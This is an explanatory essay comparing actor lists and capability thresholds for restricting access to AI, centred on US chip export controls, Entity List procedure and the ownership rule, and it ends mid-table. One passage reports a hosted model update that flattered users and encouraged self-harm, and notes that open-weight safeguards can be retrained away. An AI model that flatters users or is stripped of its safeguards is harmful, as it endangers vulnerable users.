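# Actor lists versus capability thresholds as the basis for restricting access to AI

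## Two ways to decide who gets access to AI

Governments and AI companies restrict access to some AI technology, including the most capable models, the specialised chips that train and run them, and the computing power that data centres rent out. Two common ways to decide who gets access are actor lists and capability thresholds. An actor list, kept by a government or a company, names the people, firms or addresses that a supplier must refuse or may supply only under a licence. A capability threshold is a technical limit above which a rule restricts access regardless of who asks. The limit can be based on a model's measured ability, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (its training compute), or a chip's performance.

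Suppose an unknown firm asks a developer for a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. A developer that uses an actor list checks the firm's name and address against the list, finds no match and grants access without considering how dangerous the model is. A developer that uses a capability threshold tests the model, finds that it exceeds the threshold and refuses, as it would refuse a hospital's security team. The first developer could give a hacking tool to a criminal gang using the firm as a front, while the second could withhold it from a firm that would have made everyone a little safer by repairing other people's software.

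Anthropic and OpenAI faced roughly this choice in April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so good at exploiting security flaws that a wide release was too dangerous, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI expanded a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Users who passed stricter identity checks would get stronger tools, up to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

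Both companies started from what the model could do and then made lists of users to admit. A firm that nobody has listed is refused by default under such a list, whereas it would get access by default under an actor list, which names the users to exclude.

### Four bases of control

Export regulators have been sorting requests for longer than the AI industry has, and much of the vocabulary comes from export law. In the United States, the main authority for chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It also tells them to establish whether the customer does other things, such as financing or freight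 forwarding, that support a weapons project. The first four facts correspond to four bases on which a rule can restrict access.

| Basis | Example from US rules | What the seller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Item, including its capability | Chips above a set performance | Its own product |
| Destination | Advanced chips bound for Malaysia or Brazil | Where the goods finally end up |
| End user | Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company | Who the customer really is |
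| End use | Goods that might go into weapons of mass destruction | What the customer intends, now and later |

A capability threshold belongs in the first row and an actor list in the third. The last column partly explains why regulators like technical thresholds. A chip company can measure its own chips, but it relies mostly on customers to tell it who they are and what they plan to do.

Export lawyers use "list-based controls" to mean controls on a list of specific technologies, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Newcomers may take the term to mean lists of banned customers, but controls on listed customers are called end-user controls. The United States keeps both kinds of list. The Commerce Control List covers goods, software and technology, and one of its entries contains a performance limit for chips, so that limit is a list-based control. The Entity List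 names parties, so restrictions based on it are end-user controls.

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997, to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *Entity List* page notes that the grounds for listing have since widened to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how officials will treat applications. Often the answer is every item under the regulations, down to ordinary goods that the customer's neighbour could import freely. BIS can also list an address without any name attached, when several listed parties share it or when it does not know who is operating there. (How a party gets onto the list, and how long that takes, is a subject of its own. So is the ownership rule, which would extend listings to firms that listed parties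 own by half or more, and which BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps on hold until 10 January 2027.)

Few rules in practice use only one basis. Even the Commerce Control List is used with a Country Chart. The exporter finds the item's entry, notes the reason for the control, and checks the destination's row to see whether a licence is required. A technical threshold in export law therefore usually applies to some countries and not others, whereas a company's own threshold for its models may apply to everyone.

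A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses all four bases at once. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of raw computing power, which is equivalent to 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts sales to companies with US headquarters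 if the seller reports them. The data centre control also distinguishes by end use, as it excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for online shops and social media.

The headquarters test in that rule restricts access by identity without using a list. It covers a Chinese start-up founded yesterday, which no actor list could do, but it also covers every harmless business with a parent company in China. Much of later AI policy depends on this middle ground between naming particular parties and restricting everybody.

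Proposals for AI models combine the two bases more systematically, so that how much a user's identity matters depends on the model's capability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders a head start, sets out a scale from promoting access to low-risk capabilities, to managing access, to denying it by default. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep less capable systems broadly accessible and reserve the most capable ones for users with a legitimate need. It would also set a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

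### Licences, presumptions and customer checks

In export control, a licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. A licence requirement is therefore not the same as a ban, and its effect depends on how officials review applications. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. An October 2025 listing in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, concerns goods diverted to Iran. It requires a licence for all items subject to the regulations and applies a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban. When a sale falls under one policy for the item and another for the customer, BIS denies the application if either policy requires it.

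Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can see certain technical data. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports* page. This rule also combines the two approaches, since it depends on both whether the technology is on the control list and the person's nationality.

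Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify a customer's identity, owners and purpose, before and during service. They go further than screening, which only compares a customer's details with an actor list and so cannot flag a firm that is on no list. How much further they go depends on who sets the standard. BIS's guidance is fairly permissive. It tells exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer who declines the installation and training that normally come with a machine. Exporters who see a red flag must inquire, and should drop the sale or refer the matter to BIS if the answers don't resolve the doubt. Otherwise they have no duty to check what the customer says, unless another provision requires it. The guidance also warns against "self-blinding", for example telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning what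 they want the product for.

OpenAI's programme, by contrast, requires users to prove who they are before they get the stronger tools, whether or not anything about them looks odd. This makes a large difference for the unknown firm that requests a hacking model, since a plausible story may be enough under the exporters' standard.

### What there is to restrict

An access rule can apply to chips, rented computing, model weights or hosted access. These differ in how often anyone can check who is using them.

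A chip seller can check the buyer at the sale, but the chip may later change hands, and finding out requires an inspection abroad, which the host government can obstruct. US rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, but those companies could avoid the shipment by renting the same chips in someone else's data centre. The November 2026 rule addresses this gap. It takes advantage of the data centre's ability to keep checking renters as they return for more computing time. A data centre that starts serving such customers above the threshold needs a licence from that point, even if it bought the chips years earlier.

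Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. The US first placed export controls on weights in January 2025, when BIS created a category for those of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the category in November 2026. Export controls would be hard to apply to published weights anyway, because the regulations generally don't cover publicly available technology and software.

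With hosted access, people use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places hosted access on a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights anyone can download. Because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, the developer can check customers against the actor list both at signup and as the list changes, watch for misuse, and cut customers off. For this reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would make identity, logging and revocation conditions of access to the most capable systems.

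*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what a developer gives up by publishing weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, because nothing can reliably stop people from using and sharing their copies. Users can also disable the filters that come with a downloaded model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

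Download sites can remove a published model, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that let developers trace modified versions to their source, and notes that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. None of these measures identifies the user. An actor list can't be applied to published weights because there is no customer relationship in which to apply it. A capability threshold still works, but only once, when the developer decides whether to publish.

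Hosted access can also lose some of its advantage. OpenAI warns that it may know less about the user and their purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform, and that it may limit access to its most permissive models for customers who want it to retain no data. A host can check users repeatedly if it sets up its service to see who is using it.

### The October 2022 shift

US policy on chip exports to China is the clearest case of a government moving from actor lists to capability thresholds. For years, the US restricted chips mainly according to who would receive them and how they would be used. According to CSET, the earlier technology-based controls covered some types of chip but not graphics processing units (GPUs), which came to dominate AI, and officials approved most licence applications. Named companies and military users faced much stricter rules.

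The United States listed increasingly important companies over time. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* begins with the telecoms company ZTE, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran. Huawei followed in 2019. In December 2020 the United States added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, with a presumption of denial for items uniquely required to make the most advanced chips, so this listing already included a technical threshold. It also reflected the US government's belief that China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military sectors. If that is right, any capable civilian firm might pass technology to the army, and listing known military suppliers one at a time will always leave out some of these firms.

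Restrictions disclosed on 1 September 2022 blocked the chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 7 October, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced general rules. These added high-performance chips to the Commerce Control List and required a licence for equipment going to Chinese factories that made chips beyond stated technical limits, such as memory chips with 128 layers or more. Ownership still mattered, because licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinationals were reviewed case by case.

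For AI chips, though, the buyer's name had largely stopped mattering. The October 2022 rules meant that even an unlisted Chinese university with no military ties could no longer buy a top GPU without a licence. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes the rules as a ban on selling high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China, and as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy.

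Nvidia kept selling China slightly slower chips that stayed under the threshold, so BIS revised it in October 2023. According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), licences to export a chip to China now faced a presumption of denial if its total processing performance was 4,800 or more, or if it was 1,600 or more and the chip had enough performance per square millimetre. BIS also kept listing companies by name, including 140 in December 2024. A listing can cut a particular firm off even from goods that fall well below the country-wide threshold.

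## How a name gets onto a list, and how late

A listing matters most for a company that the chip thresholds miss. Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that rents out computing capacity for training AI models, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials have been looking since 2024 into whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The committee that decides on listings has 30 days to vote on a proposed name, so the formal procedure explains very little of the delay.

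### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments have seats. Any of these agencies can propose a name to the chair. Outsiders have no formal role at this stage, although a press report or a tip from a competitor may well prompt an agency to act.

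BIS's rules require the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. The party need not have broken US export law, and BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) add that under the main provision the activities need not involve American goods. The Megaspeed listing is based entirely on risk. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule listing the company cites a significant risk of chip diversion but does not state that any diversion took place.

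Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority of the committee can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. The full text, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, gives the committee 30 days to vote after the chair first circulates a proposal, unless all the members agree to extend the limit. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president. If any of these bodies fails to reach a majority in time, the matter moves up a level automatically. The committee also sets the licence terms of each entry.

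The chair then passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register. The vote counts as clearance from every member agency, so nobody has to approve the text again. The supplement sets no deadline for this last step. Instead of publishing, the committee can have officials write to particular exporters to tell them that they need a licence to supply a given party, in which case other sellers don't know about the requirement.

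Most US regulations go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites objections and answers them before the rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS skip this for listings, so the target usually learns of its listing when the public does. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, a day before its formal publication. Goods already in transit are often exempt for a short period. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes an October 2024 rule that let shipments already aboard a carrier continue if they left the country before 22 November.

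A listed party can ask to be removed by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with reasons and documents. BIS reviews the request first, which can add time, and the committee has 30 calendar days from when it receives the request. The restrictions stay in force until the committee has agreed and BIS has published the removal. BIS (2008) added the right to request removal to the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing.

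ZTE got off the list in 2017, about a year after BIS added it, by pleading guilty to sanctions violations in a settlement with the Justice Department. Other removals have depended on new facts. In November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese entry after reviewing "additional information" (BIS, 2025). Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), which covered that removal, also reported that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of components, had won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after BIS took action.

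OFAC also designates parties without a prior hearing and lets them petition for removal afterwards, but its restrictions are much more severe. Its main list freezes whatever the party owns under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with it. The Entity List restricts exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. An American company may still do other business with a listed firm, though BIS regards any such transaction as a red flag, and a bank may wire the firm money if the payment isn't connected to an unlawful sale. OFAC's restrictions also cover companies at least half owned by listed parties, whereas BIS has suspended its own version of that rule.

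### Entries that name only an address

Some entries give a street address and no company. A new company costs little to register, and several can share one office, so whoever runs them can abandon a listed name and continue under another at the same address. Listing the address also covers the replacement, even if BIS has never heard of it.

*Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List*, from ERAI, an information service for electronics buyers, describes how the committee added two addresses under China and one under Turkey in August 2024. Officials had linked them to large-scale transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia and to many firms that seemed likely to break the export rules. Three of the 29 entries in the October 2025 rule were also addresses.

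Listing an address is less precise than listing a company, because the licence requirement covers every business there, including any that has nothing to do with the smuggling. The owner or operator of the address can ask the committee to remove it. When BIS has listed a company but not its address, other businesses in the building are less affected, but an exporter must still check that its customer there is not the listed company under another name and does not plan to pass the goods on to that company.

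### How late listings come

List lag is the time between a party becoming a known risk and being listed. The starting point varies by case, since the first sign of risk may be a news report, an investigation or the listing of a parent company.

| Party | First dated sign | Date of listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Reuters report on sales to Iran, March 2012 | March 2016 | About 4 years |
| Huawei | Reuters report on a partner's offer to Iran, December 2012 | May 2019 | Over 6 years |
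| 38 more Huawei affiliates | Listing of Huawei, May 2019 | August 2020 | 15 months |
| Six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker | Listing of Inspur Group, March 2023 | March 2025 | 2 years |
| Megaspeed | US investigation, opened in 2024 | November 2026 | 22 to 35 months |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | Committee approval, 2025 | Not listed by 23 November 2026 | At least 10 months |

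The cases are skewed towards long delays, because BIS listings within weeks of the first evidence rarely make news. A press report in 2012 was also not proof. Still, the delays lasted months or years, and in several cases the government already suspected the party or had listed its parent.

The Megaspeed dates come from an unusually detailed public statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). According to the statement, Commerce opened the investigation after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list that June. In the same month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. Megaspeed was therefore on a private actor list 17 months before it was on the official one, though only after the government had requested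 records. Parts of Nvidia may not have known about the listing, since Faisal found that the company's directory still showed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in November 2026.

How much a delay matters depends on what else restricts the party. Chinese companies like DeepSeek already need a licence for the most advanced chips, so a late listing mainly leaves them able to buy goods below the threshold. The United States did not require such a licence for a Singapore company with no Chinese parent until the rule of 19 November 2026, four days before Megaspeed's listing. Listing Megaspeed earlier would have been the obvious way to stop sales to it. A late listing stops future shipments but does not recover chips that have already arrived.

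### Huawei, 2019 to 2026

Huawei's case shows how much work can remain after the first listing. BIS listed the company in May 2019, for reasons Steinfeld compares to those in ZTE's case, and issued a temporary general licence so that existing networks and phones could keep running. The listing covered goods subject to US export rules, which generally did not apply to a chip that a Taiwanese factory made to Huawei's own design, even if the factory used American machines.

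In August 2020 the Commerce Department closed much of that gap by extending the restrictions to foreign-made items that depended on US technology and were destined for Huawei's products, ending the temporary licence, and listing 38 more affiliates. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, presented this as a way to stop Huawei from working through third parties. For the previous 15 months, an exporter could treat a separately incorporated affiliate as an ordinary customer if the affiliate wasn't acting as a front for a listed company.

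Suppliers took years to adjust to the change. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes a penalty of about $36 million that BIS imposed on the German company Bosch in June 2026. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software for Huawei without the licences that the 2020 rules required. According to BIS, Bosch's small US export control team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the new rule. A large company that knew who its customer was could still misjudge what the listing covered.

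### What sellers and targets do after a listing

Some suppliers look for ways to keep selling to a customer after it is listed. After BIS listed one of its customers, the American equipment maker Applied Materials moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work done there made the machines foreign products, but the test they used comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, this was the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, so the equipment was worth roughly $126 million.

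Targets can also start new companies. Kharon (2025), which sells data for screening customers, reported that some Chinese technology firms set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Matt Axelrod, formerly BIS's head of export enforcement, told Kharon that this was "easy" without an ownership rule. Kharon benefits if the problem looks large, but Axelrod's account matches BIS guidance, under which a listing does not automatically extend to a legally separate subsidiary.

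These individual cases come from people who were caught or who were looking for evasion. They show that trade gets around listings, and in one case how much, but not what share of a listed firm's purchases continues. Stockpiling is harder still to measure, because buying extra goods before a listing is legal. The reprieve after a listing lets a little of it continue, but covers only goods already in transit.

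### Why the delay

**Evidence** takes time to collect, particularly abroad. Commerce needed Nvidia's sales records and Singapore's cooperation with an inspection to show specific facts about Megaspeed. Governments can also interpret the same facts differently. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned the former chief executive and barred her from returning, and that investigations continued.

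A criminal case can delay a listing further. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce suspended its own inquiry because prosecutors asked it to. But a listing need not wait for a prosecution to end, since BIS listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open and no charges had been reported. The listing came a week after the Commerce and Justice departments remarked on how much public attention the company had attracted, and publicity may have influenced the timing.

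Disagreement between agencies probably explains less of the delay than one might expect. A majority is enough to add a name, a deadlocked proposal moves up automatically, and one reluctant department can't block the others for long unless it persuades somebody more senior. Staffing is a more likely explanation. Miller & Chevalier mentions heavy turnover at BIS and a long government shutdown among the reasons the agency engaged less with the public and processed licences more slowly. But BIS published the October 2025 additions during that shutdown, so it could evidently still add names when it wanted to, even while short-staffed.

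Diplomacy became the main suspected cause of delay during the US-China trade truce. BIS added 82 entities in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, about as many in total as the 140 it had added in a single package in December 2024. It then added none for 411 days, until the Megaspeed rule. By June 2026 the pause was already the longest in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of CSIS, quoted by Reuters.

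Reuters also reported that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held back for fear of raising tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters story by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had tried to avoid listing Chinese entities since late 2025. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

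The pause is on the public record, but the reason for it comes from unnamed sources. That reason fits with the suspension of the ownership rule, which BIS announced during the same trade talks. Unlike the other causes, it also explains why listings could stall after the committee has voted, when the evidence is in, the agencies have settled their differences, and BIS has only to draft and publish the entries. But BIS stopped listing companies everywhere, including in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which had appeared in the October 2025 rule. Sparing Beijing doesn't obviously require that, and staffing may account for some of the pause.

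The Megaspeed rule left the pause on China largely in place, since its seven entries are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Press reports describe one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but the rule names no parent. Technical limits can go out of date too, but a capability threshold already in force doesn't need a new decision about each new Chinese buyer, so diplomats have fewer opportunities to delay it.

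### The due-process objection

A company can lose access to American technology without warning because officials consider it a risk, and it has no easy way to appeal outside the executive branch. It can ask the committee that listed it to reconsider, but removal requires a unanimous vote, and the committee's decision is final under the export rules. An agency that disagrees can escalate the matter, but the company cannot. Doug Jacobson, an export control lawyer, told The Wire China that a Singaporean client was "in limbo" on the list when he appealed to senior Commerce officials early in the first Trump administration.

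Courts offer limited help because, as Steinfeld describes, judges defer to the government on national security and foreign affairs. Steinfeld cites a 1999 decision that upheld OFAC's use of financial sanctions and a 2020 decision that dismissed a Huawei challenge to a ban on federal use of its equipment. Neither case was about the Entity List, so they only suggest how a court might treat a listing. Alibaba may provide a more direct test, as it has denied that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and said it will pursue all legal avenues.

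The usual reply is that warning a target would defeat the purpose. A company that knew it would lose access in a month could order a year's supply of chips, move equipment to an affiliate or set up a new buyer. The argument is persuasive for a listing that would otherwise come as a surprise, and the Applied Materials and Kharon cases suggest that people react quickly when they see business at risk.

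The argument that advance notice would let a firm stockpile is much less persuasive when the listing is late. American agents interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive 17 months before the company appeared on the list, and DeepSeek has been able to read about its own pending listing since June 2026. Both had plenty of time to prepare, but neither had a formal chance to answer the case against it. The stockpiling argument also no longer applies once a firm is listed, so it is no reason to deny the firm a proper hearing then. An independent reviewer could examine a listing within weeks while the restrictions stayed in place. This would protect innocent firms better than the present system does, without giving guilty ones more time to buy.

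Technical controls don't always involve more consultation than listings. Steinfeld notes that BIS is supposed to seek comments before it designates controlled technologies, which it doesn't have to do before listing an actor. But BIS issued its October 2022 chip rules as an interim final rule, a form that takes effect first, with comments invited later. A Chinese university that can't buy a top GPU because of a threshold still loses something, but unlike a listed university, it hasn't been named as a security risk.

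### The case for lists

Even so, a published list is easy to use. Each entry gives a name, usually with aliases and an address, next to the licence terms. The US government publishes its various lists in combined form, and exporters can sign up for an email when BIS changes its own list. A small supplier can look up a customer without testing a product, employing an engineer or judging what the customer really wants.

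Lists also leave most parties unrestricted. The 143 entries that BIS added between March and October 2025 restricted only the listed parties and addresses, so other firms in the same countries could keep buying. The October 2022 chip rules covered all of China. An actor list for AI models could let a developer refuse one laboratory while still serving the rest of the country.

An entry identifies the customer more precisely than the goods. Megaspeed's entry, for example, requires a licence for every item under the export rules, including office computers as well as AI chips, and officials refuse these licences by default. BIS can write narrower entries. Under SMIC's, suppliers of equipment for older chips, above 10 nanometres, still had some chance of a licence.

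## Shell companies and the rules on ownership

BIS put Geovis Technology on the Entity List in 2024 because of its connections to companies that support China's high-altitude balloon programme. BIS did not list Geovis Environment Technology, a subsidiary in which Geovis Technology holds a 65 percent stake. Bacic (2025) reports in *What a BIS 50% Rule Would Mean for Compliance* that the subsidiary has sold services to its parent, and data-processing systems to a Chinese military university that has been on the list since 2015. American suppliers may still treat the subsidiary as an ordinary Chinese customer, as long as their goods don't go on to the parent.

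### Why a listed firm's subsidiary can still buy

BIS has traditionally looked at whether a related company is "legally distinct" from the listed one. A branch has no separate legal identity, so the listing covers it even if it trades under a different name. A subsidiary is a separate company in law, so its parent's listing does not cover it, even if the parent owns every share. BIS's account in the Federal Register (2025) shows that the old standard was narrower still and covered only branches in the listed company's own country, so a listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia generally fell outside the restrictions.

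The main limit on such sales depends on what the supplier knows. BIS warns, in guidance summarised by Kharon, that dealing with an unlisted company that acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed one would probably break the export rules. A shell company has no real business of its own, and others use it to hold assets or make purchases. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, and an exporter who sees only a name, an address and a purchase order may have no reason to suspect the others.

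BIS could list the subsidiaries one at a time, and often did. It complained that this took a lot of staff time and that a listed firm could respond by founding another company, which lawyers call the "whack-a-mole" problem.

### How the ownership rule counts

In September 2025 BIS adopted the 50 percent test that OFAC already applied to companies owned by sanctioned parties, and called its version the Affiliates Rule. The test adds together the stakes of all listed owners.

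Suppose a chip distributor has two shareholders on the Entity List, one with 30 percent and the other with 25. Together they own 55 percent, so an exporter would need a licence to supply the distributor, just as if BIS had listed it. If its only listed shareholder had 49 percent, the rule would not apply.

| Who owns the customer | Outcome under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|
| Two listed firms, with 30 and 25 percent | Restricted |
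| One listed firm, with 49 percent | Not restricted, but the exporter should investigate further |
| A company that is itself half owned by listed firms, with 50 percent | Restricted, though the listed firms' indirect share is only 25 percent |
| A company that is 49 percent owned by a listed firm, with 100 percent | Not restricted, though the listed firm's indirect share is 49 percent |
| An unlisted person who also owns a listed firm | Not restricted |

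The third and fourth rows look odd because the calculation starts again at each level of ownership. Once restricted parties own 50 percent of a company, the rule treats it as fully restricted, and any company it owns at least half of becomes restricted too. A company just below 50 percent is treated as unrestricted, and so are its subsidiaries. The method sometimes gives strange results, but a compliance officer can apply it one level at a time without multiplying fractions through a long chain of owners.

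The last row follows because the rule extends restrictions from a listed party down to the entities it owns, never up to its parent. The rule also counts only ownership, so it does not apply to a company when a listed firm appoints its whole board but holds only 40 percent of its shares.

When a company's owners face different licence terms, the strictest terms apply to the company, however small the stake of the owner who faces them. In BIS's example, one owner needs a licence for everything and faces a presumption of denial, while the other needs one only for items on the control list and gets case-by-case review. Their jointly owned company gets the harsher treatment whether the first owner has 35 percent and the second 15, or the other way round. Stakes also add up across lists. In an example from Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), a company would be restricted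 if it were owned 20 percent by a party on the Entity List, 20 percent by one on a separate list of military users and 10 percent by one under certain financial sanctions.

If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, the rule also requires it to find out, get a licence or rely on one of the few exceptions. Liability is strict, so an exporter who misses a listed owner by honest mistake can still face a penalty. A large minority stake, or directors in common with a listed firm, is a red flag that calls for more checks.

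### Six weeks in force

BIS released the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, put it into effect the same day, and invited public comments afterwards. A temporary licence let some sales continue until 28 November, mostly to affiliates in friendly countries and to joint ventures with American or allied partners.

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after it had been in force for 42 days. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes the suspension as part of a trade deal with China. Under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the restrictions were to return automatically a year later. Until then, the old "legally distinct" standard applies again, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

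The automatic return did not happen, because on 9 November 2026 BIS published an extension in the Federal Register that keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, and BIS has put off considering the public comments until a later rulemaking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing work on a broader agreement with China. On the day BIS published its notice, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that decision to the latest round of trade talks. Exporters therefore can't be sure which standard will apply to a shipment in late January.

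### How many companies the rule would cover

The usual figures come from firms that sell ownership data and benefit from large numbers. Before the rule came out, Kharon (2025) counted 3,396 parties on the Entity List and estimated that the rule would add thousands of subsidiaries, almost none of them previously on any government list, in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Those jurisdictions include the United States, but the rule as issued excludes companies based there.

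WireScreen (2025), which specialises in Chinese companies, found more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would restrict, about fifteen times the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the list. But the total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, and some affiliates of parties on the other lists that the rule covers. WireScreen also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active subsidiary above the 50 percent line, so much of the increase comes from large groups with many subsidiaries.

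BIS expected about 245 extra licence applications a year, which is very few for thousands of newly restricted companies. Many of those companies probably buy nothing that falls under US export rules, and some exporters would rather drop a customer than apply for a licence that officials are likely to refuse.

Like a listing, the rule would matter inside China mainly for goods below the chip threshold, such as ordinary servers and many parts and tools for chip factories.

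### Buying a company without showing identification

An ownership rule works only if somebody can identify the owners. Corporate service providers, the firms that register companies for clients, are often best placed to do so. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says that authorities must be able to trace a company to the person who really controls it, known as the beneficial owner.

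In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers ask for the documents that would make this possible. They invented 21 consultants, gave each a common name from his supposed country, and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Every consultant wanted a company in order to cut taxes, limit liability and keep his affairs confidential. In most of the emails, the consultant also asked what identity documents he would need.

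The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each recipient got. In the baseline version, the consultant came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Guinea or Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF rules or possible penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

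A provider passed only if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document. Among those that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. The table shows the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that led to an offer of a company with no identification required.

| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
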